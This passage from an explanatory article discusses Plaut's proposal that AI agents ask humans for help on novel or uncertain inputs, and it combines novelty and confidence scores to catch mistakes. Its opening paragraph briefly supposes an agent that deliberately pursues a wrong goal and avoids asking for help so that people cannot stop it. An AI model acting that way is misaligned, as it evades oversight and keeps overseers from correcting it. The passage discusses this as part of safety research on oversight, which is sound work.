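An agent that deliberately pursues the wrong goal might also avoid asking for help, since a person would stop it. Plaut accepts this and says his approach is not meant to catch such an agent after deployment. He wants developers to use it during training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its true objective and has a reason to ask.

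### Mistakes on familiar inputs

A system can fail on inputs that look familiar, which is the main objection to relying on novelty warnings. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is novel to a car designed for Europe, and a rare European sign may have too few training images. But the car may also fail on a sign that was in its training data, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the model never learned that sign. A novelty score is unlikely to flag this failure, or mistakes that come from biases in the task data.

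Plaut's agenda leaves out problems already present in training, harm that arises when several individually safe agents interact, and most privacy problems. But he treats uncertainty itself as a warning sign, which extends the approach to some familiar inputs. His group tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right. This was true even of chat models with badly calibrated probabilities, and the predictions were better for more capable models.

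Combining a novelty score with a confidence score should therefore catch more mistakes than either alone, as in the example with the hidden car and the tuk-tuk. Neither will catch a familiar input that the model confidently gets wrong. Developers can estimate how common these errors are by having people check a random sample of the answers that raised no warning. If they check 500 and find no mistakes, the error rate among such answers is probably below 0.6%, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source.
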